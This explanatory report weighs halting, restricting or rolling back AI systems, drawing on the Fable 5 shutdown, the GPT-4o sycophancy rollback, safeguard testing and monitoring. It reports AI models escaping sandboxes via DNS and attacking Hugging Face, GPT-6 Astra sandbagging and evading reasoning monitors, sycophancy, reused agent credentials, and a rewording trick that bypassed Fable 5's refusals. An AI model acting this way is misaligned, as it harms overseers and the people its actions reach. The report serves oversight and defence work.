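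Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The concept applies to many AI decisions because a developer can put a halted model back into service a week later, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again.

However, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not the development went ahead. This is a weak point in the argument, because some information about an AI system comes only from use, such as how often real customers set off a fault. A halt delays that learning along with the harm. A supporter of halting can reply that testers can learn a good deal from a model that is out of service and from logs of its earlier use. In the worked example, the two-day test gives the same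 information whether or not the system is halted. The reply is weaker when the question is how millions of ordinary users behave.

A halt can also cause irreversible losses, and the OECD makes the same point about policies in general. A customer that rebuilds its software around a rival's model may never return. A small developer with one product may go bankrupt within two weeks. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time passes. He says the word can refer either to the value of keeping choices open, as in the dam example, or to losses that differ in kind from others, such as the loss of something unique.

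The second meaning may justify giving some losses more weight than their price, but how much more is a moral judgement that can't be derived from the mathematics of waiting. In the worked example, counting the $2bn loss double would lower the break-even chance from 1.25 to 0.625 per cent, which is still within the experts' range. The decision-maker would have to count the loss twelve and a half times to justify a halt at 0.1 per cent. Extra weight on irreversible loss therefore settles whether to halt only for people who make that weight very large or whose range of estimates is narrower.

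### Precaution and Sunstein's objection

The precautionary principle, which has influenced law in many countries, offers a simpler answer. Its strongest form, as described in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), requires people who create a potential risk to prove that their activity is safe, and requires regulators to act even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. A regulator who applied this form to the worked example would halt the model, because the developer cannot rule out a 5 per cent chance of a $2bn loss.

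Sunstein rejects the form of the precautionary principle that forbids any option not proven safe, because "it leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including inaction, so the principle forbids them all. If security teams use an AI model to find flaws in hospital software, for example, nobody can prove that halting the model is safe. The principle seems to give clear advice only when people consider the danger of running the system and ignore the danger of stopping it.

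A defender of precaution can reply that the risks of halting and waiting need not be equally serious. If the worst result of a halt is two weeks of lost sales and the worst result of waiting is a failed power grid, guarding against the power failure is a coherent policy even when nobody can estimate its probability. Sunstein accepts part of this argument in *Paralyzing Principle*, where he agrees that spending money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster makes sense, as buying insurance does. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) defends two narrower principles of this kind. Regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing an irreversible harm later when they don't know its size or likelihood, and they should take special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible.

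If the true chance of harm is 0.1 per cent, the halt costs $20m and prevents $1.6m of expected loss, so the decision-maker is in effect paying $18.4m to insure against the worst case. That is probably too much if the worst case is a $2bn loss that a large economy can absorb, but it might be reasonable if the harm would kill many people or put a whole industry out of action. The decision-maker also has to assess the worst case of halting just as carefully, since it may be much worse than lost sales.

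The range of estimates can be a reason to halt briefly and test, even for someone who rejects the precautionary principle. In the example, a two-day halt costs about $2.9m. If a test during those two days can show whether the chance of harm is nearer 0.1 or 5 per cent, the decision-maker no longer has to choose a weight or a burden of proof.

### Costs of a halt that are easy to miss

Lost revenue is the easiest cost to count because the developer has the figures. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 had several others. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company disabled both models for all customers to comply.

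A firm that depends on a model may not know how many of its programs use it. After the order, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and customer workflows for connections to Fable 5. Some software switches automatically to a developer's newest model, so a firm could have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* reports that William Wright, the head of a security firm, predicted a "huge logistical problem" for partners in critical industries.

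Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That figure overstates the damage from the halt, because few customers can have come to depend on the model in three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The loss to a user is the difference between the halted model and the best substitute, plus the work of switching. The same halt a year later would probably have done far more damage.

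Halting an AI model can take away a tool that security teams use to find flaws before attackers do. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had found that Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but did so when asked to "fix this code". The model could also write proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate a flaw. Attackers can build on these programs, and defenders can use them to understand and repair the flaw. Within four days of the shutdown, nearly 150 security leaders had signed a letter asking the government to reverse its order, according to *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026).

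The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Like Anthropic, they also argued that other models could do what had alarmed the government, as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports. These arguments are in tension, because defenders have lost little if other models are just as good at finding flaws, and if Fable 5 is better, attackers have also lost a better tool for finding them.

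Both arguments can be correct if the jailbreak gave attackers only what other models already offered, while defenders used Fable 5 for a wider range of work. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, gave another reason why a halt might affect the two sides differently. He said in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* that defenders are "bound by policy" and attackers are not. None of these critics estimated the break-ins that defenders would fail to prevent, but even a modest figure could matter. If defenders would have used the model in the worked example to prevent $15m of damage in 14 days, the cost of the halt would rise to $35m, and the halt would no longer be worthwhile.

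When an AI system is withdrawn, its users may move to one with weaker safeguards. The Chinese company Zhipu launched its model GLM-5.2 one day after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that businesses and developers in many countries began to reconsider their dependence on American models. This is evidence of interest in alternatives, but it does not show how many users switched. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the next version, GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in tests by the security firm Irregular. The model completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once.

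Most companies that switch models do no harm by it, but a halt prevents less harm when attackers switch. If half of the attackers blocked by the halt in the worked example switch to another model that serves them equally well, the halt prevents 40 per cent of the expected loss instead of 80. It then saves $16m, which is less than its cost.

If reports of weaknesses lead to sudden shutdowns, companies may look less hard for weaknesses or tell fewer people about them. The American government learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak because Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, had looked for weaknesses and reported what it found. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed several security incidents involving their agents although no comprehensive federal rule required them to do so. Companies can stop making such voluntary disclosures.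 Security experts interviewed by Axios feared that developers would remove abilities that defenders rely on to avoid being punished for a dangerous model.

This cost is easy to leave out because it falls on later decisions. Suppose the company in the worked example will face four similar problems over the next few years, and a timely halt would gain $12m each time. If today's halt makes the company 30 percentage points more likely to conceal each problem, the expected loss is $14.4m, more than the $12m that today's halt gains. But a halt could also persuade developers to test more thoroughly before release. The effect depends largely on whether a company that reports a fault gets a chance to repair it, and whether concealing a fault costs the company more than a halt. A regulator who never halts a system for fear of discouraging reports loses much of the benefit of receiving them.

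## Choosing between restriction, rollback and full shutdown

The comparison so far was between a running model and a complete halt, but a developer usually has less disruptive options. O'Brien and colleagues group these by what the developer limits: who uses the model, how often, what it can do and what they use it for, with shutdown last. The table follows their scheme. Its speeds are rough estimates for a company that already has the controls in place.

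| Measure | What it stops | How fast | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block named users | Known abusers | Minutes | Abusers with new accounts, or whom nobody has noticed | Little, unless the block hits an innocent customer |
| Admit only approved users | Everyone the company has not vetted | Hours with a ready list, weeks without | Misuse through an approved account | All other users lose the model |
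| Cap the number of requests | Harm that needs many attempts | Minutes | Harm that needs one good answer | Heavy users and agents slow down |
| Filter or remove a function | One kind of output or action | Minutes for an existing switch, days for a new filter | Wordings that the filter fails to recognise | Some legitimate requests fail |
| Forbid a use | Customers who follow the rules | Hours to announce, longer to enforce | Anyone who hides the use | Honest customers in that field lose a tool |
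| Remove the model | All use through the developer's servers | Minutes to hours | Copies held elsewhere | Everybody loses the model |

Blocking a user works only if the developer knows who sent a request. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers can identify paying customers more easily than the people who use those customers' applications. If a patient misuses a hospital's assistant, for example, the developer may see only the hospital's account. It then has to either ask the hospital to find the patient or block the whole hospital's access.

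Limiting access to approved users is much stricter, but it still relies on those users keeping their accounts secure. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers keeping its approved customers connected while it repairs a filter, but decides against it because attackers could use another firm's leaked model to break into those customers' accounts.

A cap on requests helps when an attacker needs many attempts. If a working attack takes 500 attempts and each account is capped at 20 a day, an attacker needs 25 days with one account but only half a day with 50. A cap can also make long-running agents impractical. In a hypothetical scenario, a company raises its hourly limit, and users then build agents that attack a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services and energy firms.

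Developers can limit what a model can do by filtering its answers, shortening the text it can take into account at once, or stopping customers from retraining it. They can also retrain it themselves to refuse certain requests, but that takes longer. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a common retraining method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability, so a new jailbreak may bring those answers back.

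Most restrictions contain a problem while engineers look for a fix. They can be worthwhile even when they come too late to prevent the first harm. For example, if a user has already circulated a dangerous design, no restriction will recall it, but a filter can still stop the model from producing another.

Shutdown also has degrees. A company can take the model off the market, cut the power to the machines that run it, or destroy the weights. It can also keep the model offline until independent reviewers approve its return. Destroying the weights is the only one of these steps the company cannot reverse without retraining the model. It rarely adds protection over the next few days unless somebody is about to steal the weights.

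### Stopping an agent

An agent needs further measures because it may hold passwords, have programs running or have left work unfinished on other people's computers. The quickest measure is usually to revoke its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it into other services). This works best if every agent has its own credentials, because revoking a password that an agent shares with an employee locks the employee out too. Some services check a key only at the start of a session, so the company may also have to close any open sessions.

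The company can then restrict the agent's tools and network access. It might let the agent read files but not change them, or reach only three approved websites. This stops new actions from the company's machines but not programs the agent has already placed elsewhere. In AISI's July tests, some agents reused accounts left behind by earlier agents, so revoking one set of keys may not be enough.

Finally, somebody has to end the running tasks, including any scheduled for later or passed to other agents. Ending a task abruptly can do damage. Perez describes an oil train whose locomotive caught fire while parked in Quebec in 2013. Firefighters shut the engine down, as railway instructions directed, but the engine had been supplying air to the brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and explosions killed 47 people. Similarly, an agent moving patient records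 between two hospitals may be stopped after it has deleted a record from the first but before it has saved it at the second. Engineers should decide in advance where the agent can safely stop, and keep its logs to see what it left unfinished.

The company has to act before the agent does the damage. Carlucci and colleagues analysed agents used inside a typical AI company and found that an order to shut down an agent can come too late, either because the warning reaches the responsible person late or because the company takes too long to decide. They report that both Anthropic and OpenAI described monitoring that reviews an agent's work only after a session ends. They also question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast agents act. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time. For fast and irreversible actions, such as payments, the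 company therefore needs a limit that applies before the action, because a person who reads an alert afterwards can only prevent later ones.

### How a rollback works

A rollback can disrupt users much less than a halt, because they lose only the improvements in the latest version. But the company must have kept the old version ready to run, including its weights, instructions, filters and settings, since the same weights can behave differently under other instructions. The company also needs enough servers to run both versions during the change.

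Before moving any users, engineers should test the old version with the requests that exposed the fault. If it also writes malware, for example, the company can rule out a rollback within an hour or so. Otherwise, the company can start sending users' requests to the old version. It might begin with 1 per cent of them, check for errors and overloaded servers, and then raise the share in steps. If the danger is urgent, it can restrict the faulty function for everyone during the rollback.

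A rollback leaves the faulty version's answers in saved conversations, and the old version may continue in the same direction when it reads them. The company can start fresh conversations or delete notes that the faulty version stored about users, but some people will lose work. Software built on the faulty version can fail if it relies on a feature that the old one lacks. Customers may also have retrained their own copies of the faulty version, which stay in use unless the company withdraws them too.

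Safeguards can also stop matching the model. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company that upgrades its model overnight may be left with monitoring tuned to the previous one. If the company has adjusted its filters since the upgrade, a rollback can leave the older model with filters tuned to the newer one.

Rollback is the wrong measure if the old version shares the fault. After the Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic found that its older model Claude Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws. Replacing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 would therefore not have stopped attackers from getting help to find those flaws.

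Rollback also fails when the danger comes from a new way of using the model. If somebody publishes a free program that turns any recent chatbot into an agent that sends convincing fraudulent e-mails, last month's version may work with it just as well as the current one. A limit on automated use would do more to prevent the fraud. If the weights have been stolen or released, a rollback changes only the copy on the company's own servers.

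### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. Users reported that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's announcement of the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

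OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the release, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy. It chose the good results over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

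The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its early assessment was that these ratings had probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI also judged trials partly by such ratings. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will score better in such a trial. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model differently.

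| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the model's instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

The Sunday fix changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. A company can change this text quickly for all users, without retraining the model or moving traffic. OpenAI says the fix reduced much of the harm. It then rolled back the model itself, taking a day to do so in order to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

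OpenAI acted on complaints and its own observations without waiting for proof that the update had injured anyone. It had little to gain by waiting, because the earlier version was available and users had had the new one for only a few days. The choice is harder for a company that finds such a fault after six months, when thousands of applications depend on the new version.

The rollback may have reduced sycophancy without removing it entirely. OpenAI described the earlier version as more balanced, but its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

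OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them exactly. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even minor updates, with their known limitations. In its first post, it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when training on their feedback. These are the company's own accounts and promises, and neither post includes results showing whether the changes worked.

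### How often the power or the means to stop is missing

A decision-maker can choose only among measures that exist and that somebody has the authority to use. Perez's incident study gives some idea of how often the measure or the authority is missing. Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the incidents under rules he had developed on a separate set of 80. He excluded 187 of the 1,400 incidents because AI was incidental to the harm.

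He found that nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the remaining incidents, but that figure depends on a strict definition of stopping, which excludes withdrawals made after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of use within days, but he still counts the incident as unstopped.

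In 632 incidents, a way to stop the system was conceivable but missing. Whether people more often lacked the power or the technology to stop it depended on the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Power missing | Technical means missing | Share in which power was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

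Perez gives American courts' use of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, as an example of missing power. Critics had documented its errors and racial bias, and courts could easily have stopped consulting it, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 is an example of missing technology, because the car's driver-assistance system did not distinguish a white lorry from the bright sky and so did not brake.

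As in the physical cases, the technical means were missing in most agent incidents (30 of 35). However, 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. The study therefore provides little evidence about how to stop an agent that works on a company's files.

Classification by language models adds uncertainty. The two models agreed in 91 per cent of incidents on whether AI was central, in 80 per cent on what had stopped the system, and in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was possible. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.32 for whether a stop was possible, which is low, although kappa can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category.

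The models can also give the same wrong answer. Perez checked 24 incidents on which they agreed, chosen mostly from difficult cases, and changed the classification of five. He has no agreement rate for the division between missing power and missing technology. He also counts fabricated images and similar content as a legal gap, which raises the first three percentages in the table because most such incidents are informational, economic or societal. The finding about physical harm does not depend on that rule, but 18 of its 51 technical gaps involved chatbots rather than machines that move, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

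### When a narrow order stops the whole system

Even when the power and the means to restrict a system both exist, the means may be too crude. A company can restrict a system for certain users, places or functions only if it can tell which requests involve them. If it can't, an order that covers a few people can take the system away from everyone. Fable 5 went out of service worldwide because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

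Whether an order to restrict access leads to a full shutdown depends partly on how many mistakes the order allows. Suppose an order covers 50,000 of a company's one million users, and the company's check for covered users classifies 98 per cent of people correctly. The check would leave 1,000 covered users with access and wrongly cut off 19,000 others. If the order requires reasonable efforts, the company can use the check and keep serving the remaining 931,000 users who aren't covered. If the order forbids access by even one covered user, the company can be certain of complying only by shutting the system down for everyone. An official or judge who wants a narrow restriction should therefore find out how accurately the company can identify covered users before settling the wording.

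A company can usually restrict access by location more easily than by nationality, because a user's internet address gives an approximate location. Users can disguise their location by sending their traffic through another country, so the company can obey an order to block addresses in one country but may not be able to obey an order to keep out every person there.

Functions can be the hardest to separate, because a dangerous use and a legitimate one may draw on the same ability. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software helps both the bank's security team and a thief. Anthropic deliberately sets its hacking classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The classifier it added after the Fable 5 jailbreak also blocks more ordinary programming requests by mistake. To reduce the inconvenience, Anthropic sends blocked requests to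 the weaker Opus 4.8, in effect rolling back one request at a time. This is a sensible way to withhold Fable 5's additional abilities, but it does not withhold anything Opus 4.8 can also do.

Companies have to build the means of separation before they need it. They could prepare by:

- recording the country and line of business of each business customer, and requiring application firms to identify their own users when asked;
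- giving each function and region its own switch, including on servers run by cloud providers;
- giving each agent its own credentials, so that one can lose access without the others;
- agreeing with hospitals and similar customers what they will use during a halt, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

O'Brien and colleagues add that contracts should allow for emergency restrictions. Otherwise, a developer that has guaranteed customers uninterrupted service may feel pressure to bring a dangerous model back too early.

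Preparing to separate users by nationality might require a company to collect passport details from millions of people for an order that may never come, and thieves could steal those details. Checking only business customers would be less intrusive. In an emergency, the company could then halt the model for everyone and readmit those customers first.

### Choosing a measure

The decision-maker should choose the least disruptive measure that would prevent the predicted harm, and prepare the next stronger one. To find it, they can list the steps from the request to the damage and check which step each measure would block. A cap on requests won't prevent the harm if an attacker needs only one answer, and a rollback won't if the old version gives the same answer.

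Few measures completely block a route to harm, so it helps to compare how much each one prevents with what it costs. In the earlier example, the expected loss from running the model for 14 days was $40m, and a halt costing $20m prevented 80 per cent of it. Suppose the company could also filter the dangerous requests or admit only approved customers. The figures for these two options are again invented.

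| Measure | Share of expected loss prevented | Loss prevented | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 50% | $20m | $2m | $18m |
| Approved customers only | 75% | $30m | $9m | $21m |
| Full halt | 80% | $32m | $20m | $12m |

The filter costs the least but leaves half of the risk. Admitting only approved customers prevents almost as much expected loss as a full halt, which would cost another $11m and prevent only another $2m of expected loss. With a 2 per cent chance of harm, the halt becomes the best choice only if the possible loss is above $11bn, rather than the $2bn assumed here. A company that compared the halt only with doing nothing would have halted the model for a gain of $12m and missed the larger gain from admitting only approved customers.

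These shares are forecasts too, so the decision-maker should settle in advance what would show that the measure is failing and who will take the next step if it does. A company that admits only approved customers might decide to halt the model as soon as someone uses an approved account to produce a break-in plan. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a model's answers start to go wrong at night. An automatic limit cuts off most users, but the fault continues for the essential customers who still have access. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team shuts the model down under authority agreed beforehand. The public record doesn't show whether real companies have given anyone this authority. Carlucci and colleagues found that published safety frameworks and related documents name somebody who may extend a model's use before an audit is complete, but nobody who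 may reduce it.

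## Testing the safeguards and promises offered for continued operation

The decision to accept a developer's safeguards instead of a halt depends on how likely the safeguards are to work. In the earlier example, the threshold for that likelihood was about 42 per cent. A quick test can move the decision-maker's estimate well above or below such a threshold, but outsiders need weeks to test some claims and cannot test others at all.

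### What outsiders can check, and how soon

The table sorts eight common offers by what an outsider can find out about them. It assumes the developer cooperates and provides test accounts. The times are rough estimates.

| Offer | Within a day | Within a month | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Whether the rules forbid the feared use | Whether the company acts when a test account openly breaks them | How many customers hide a forbidden use |
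| Training the model to refuse | Whether it refuses the reported requests | How it handles new wordings and long conversations | What it will do in situations nobody has tried |
| Safety classifier | How often it blocks a known technique | How long skilled testers need to get past it, and how many harmless requests it blocks | That no working jailbreak exists |
| Access limits | Whether a stranger can open an account | Whether approved users are who they claim to be | What approved users will do |
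| Isolation from networks | Whether simple attempts to get out fail | Whether professional attackers or another AI model find a gap | That no gap remains |
| Monitoring commitment | How long the company takes to stop one staged misuse | How it responds to repeated, unannounced trials | How much misuse leaves no recognisable trace |
| Outside evaluators | What their contract lets them see and publish | Whether their main results hold when somebody repeats the tests | What the company has kept from them |
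| Promise about future conduct | Whether it has a date and a penalty | Whether the company kept earlier promises | Whether it will keep this one |

Tests that can be finished in a day mostly cover known problems. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company retests the model against old jailbreaks and uses automated attackers to look for new ones. An outsider with the list of old jailbreaks could repeat the first test in an afternoon. The search for new ones could continue indefinitely, so the decision-maker must decide how much is enough.

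Isolation can fail because of a single gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described new controls for its research machines, designed so that one compromised task could not reach the internet by itself. OpenAI had only started to introduce its stricter security requirements then. In September, a model in training used a mistake in the settings of the DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training systems. These models can try far more routes than a few human testers, but a later model may find a gap that they missed.

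Safeguards that pass separate tests can also fail together. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government testing body, found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for its users. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI at first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. A tester with only a day might well have stopped there. After further analysis, CAISI combined the weaknesses with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

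An outside reviewer can check whether a company has the means to keep a promise, though no one can test in advance whether it will. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside reviewers examine the process behind a system as well as its results, by interviewing the people who build, run and use it. If a developer promises to review every alert within an hour, for example, the reviewer can ask who is on duty overnight and read last month's records. Kim and colleagues have tried their method on only two systems, a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing assistance, and they do not claim to have shown that a good process causes good results.

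### What a block rate proves

Developers often describe a filter by its block rate, the share of dangerous requests it stops. Suppose testers send 300 dangerous requests and the filter stops them all. If the filter's true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The test is therefore good evidence against failure rates above 1 per cent, but the true rate may still be close to that.

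After n independent tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 such tests to show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent.

A safeguard that fails 1 per cent of the time gives little protection against somebody who can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. At a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, the chance would be about 5 per cent, but showing that the rate is that low would take about 30,000 tests. It may be easier to limit the number of attempts. If the developer closes an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker needs about 50 accounts to make 500 attempts.

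These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble what attackers will send, but often neither is true. If the 300 requests consist of ten techniques in 30 wordings each, and the filter treats all wordings of a technique alike, the testers have effectively run only ten tests. Up to 26 per cent of similar techniques could then still get through.

Attackers also look for the technique that works best. Suppose a filter blocks 999 out of 1,000 requests that use a known wording, but only 5 per cent of requests when the user splits the task into five innocent-looking questions. Once attackers discover the second technique, they will use it and get through nearly every time, so the 99.9 per cent block rate for the first one no longer matters. A block rate for one technique, like the figure of over 99 per cent that Anthropic gave for its new Fable 5 classifier, is therefore evidence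 that the developer has fixed one problem, but weak evidence about untested techniques.

Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. To judge such a claim, the decision-maker needs to know how many skilled people searched, for how long and with what access. These details are more useful than an overall verdict. For example, Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both its old and its new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", although Amazon's technique had got past the old ones.

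Refuting a claim takes much less testing than supporting one. If a company says its system can no longer produce a certain kind of image, a single such image disproves the claim. A failed test of Grok's filters played a part in the Dutch case.

A filter that blocks everything has a perfect block rate, so testers also have to send harmless requests. Suppose customers send a million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and a filter blocks 99 per cent of the dangerous requests and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day it stops 99 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. The company will come under pressure to loosen the filter, and once it does, the test result will no longer apply.

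A rule that allows no failures rejects many good filters. A filter that fails on average once in 1,000 requests has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300 requests. If testers instead send 1,000 requests and allow up to four failures, this filter passes more than 99 per cent of the time, which is fairer to its developer. A filter that fails once in 100 requests passes only about 3 per cent of the time, slightly less often than in the shorter test.

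### When monitoring is fast enough

A monitoring commitment can justify keeping a system in service only if the company can stop the harm before it happens:

detection time + decision time + shutdown time < time until the harm

All four times have to be counted from the same moment, such as the first suspicious request. Developers sometimes start counting later, when their monitoring system first detects a problem.

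OpenAI has published targets for responding to worrying activity in its training runs and internal tests. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting such activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's control system for research work can then stop a model's output within 35 seconds. The whole process would take about an hour, plus the time the system needs to detect the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

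An hour is fast enough for many kinds of slow misuse. The earlier attack needs 500 attempts under a cap of 20 requests a day per account, so fraudsters with five accounts would need five days, or 120 hours. Suppose the company scans all accounts every night, an analyst reviews the suspicious ones within eight hours, and blocking them takes a few minutes. Even if the fraudsters start just after a scan, the company can stop them after about 32 hours.

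The company can also miss the fraudsters on some scans and still stop them. Four scans take place early enough, and if each has a 60 per cent chance of spotting the fraudsters, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97 per cent. This assumes that the scans are independent. If the scan cannot recognise this type of attack at all, repeating it will not help. The calculation also assumes that the fraudsters have only five accounts. With 50 they could finish before the first scan, so the monitoring works only if the company's checks on who opens accounts keep them from getting that many.

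The condition fails when an agent can do irreversible harm in seconds. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, and the agent pays a forged invoice five seconds after reading it. The thief withdraws the money at once. Even if the company instantly detected the fraud and decided what to do, a 35-second shutdown would come too late.

Here the company can delay the harm instead of speeding up the monitoring. If its bank holds every payment for two hours, a one-hour response is fast enough to cancel a forged payment. The company could also require a person to approve any payment to a new supplier. But if the danger is that the agent will break into other people's computers, the company can't delay the attack this way, so it has to restrict the agent's network access in advance.

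Two incidents, both from research and training rather than public use, give some idea of how OpenAI's monitoring performs. OpenAI replayed the records of its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face through its new system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to stop them. But OpenAI knew about the attack when it built the system, so the replay, like a block rate for a known technique, doesn't show how well the system would catch a new kind of attack.

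The September escape through DNS is better evidence, because the monitoring system had to catch it as it happened. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That response is fast enough if the model needs hours to do damage once it is online, but not if it needs five minutes.

An outsider can measure the response time with a drill. Testers use an ordinary customer account to stage a harmless imitation of the feared misuse, without telling the staff on duty, and record how long the company takes to block it. Some drills should take place at night or on a weekend. Even after ten successful drills, the company might still be too slow in up to 26 per cent of cases, by the same calculation as before.

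### The limits of reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read these steps and raise an alarm if the model writes, for example, that it will hide a failed test. This works only if the model writes down what it is going to do.

OpenAI reported in its September safety overview that this kind of monitoring works less well on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and takes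 this as a sign that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

These findings mostly show what Astra can do when told to evade its monitors, not that it tries to do so in ordinary work. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from Astra's system card saying that the decline also appears in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The commentary predicts that within a year, OpenAI will very probably no longer be able to rely on reading the chain of thought as it does now. This forecast is quite uncertain because it is based on a trend between two models.

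A decision-maker should therefore give less weight to a clean record when the monitor mainly reads the model's reasoning. Monitors that check actions are less vulnerable, because a network log records a connection to an unknown server whatever the agent has written. OpenAI's system checks actions and the model's internal activity as well as its reasoning, and OpenAI describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection behind training the model to behave well. Astra's ability to underperform undetected also makes a test that finds little dangerous ability less reassuring, since the model could have been hiding it.

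Competition could make AI models' reasoning harder to read across the industry. OpenAI's Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without producing text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on a common industry standard.

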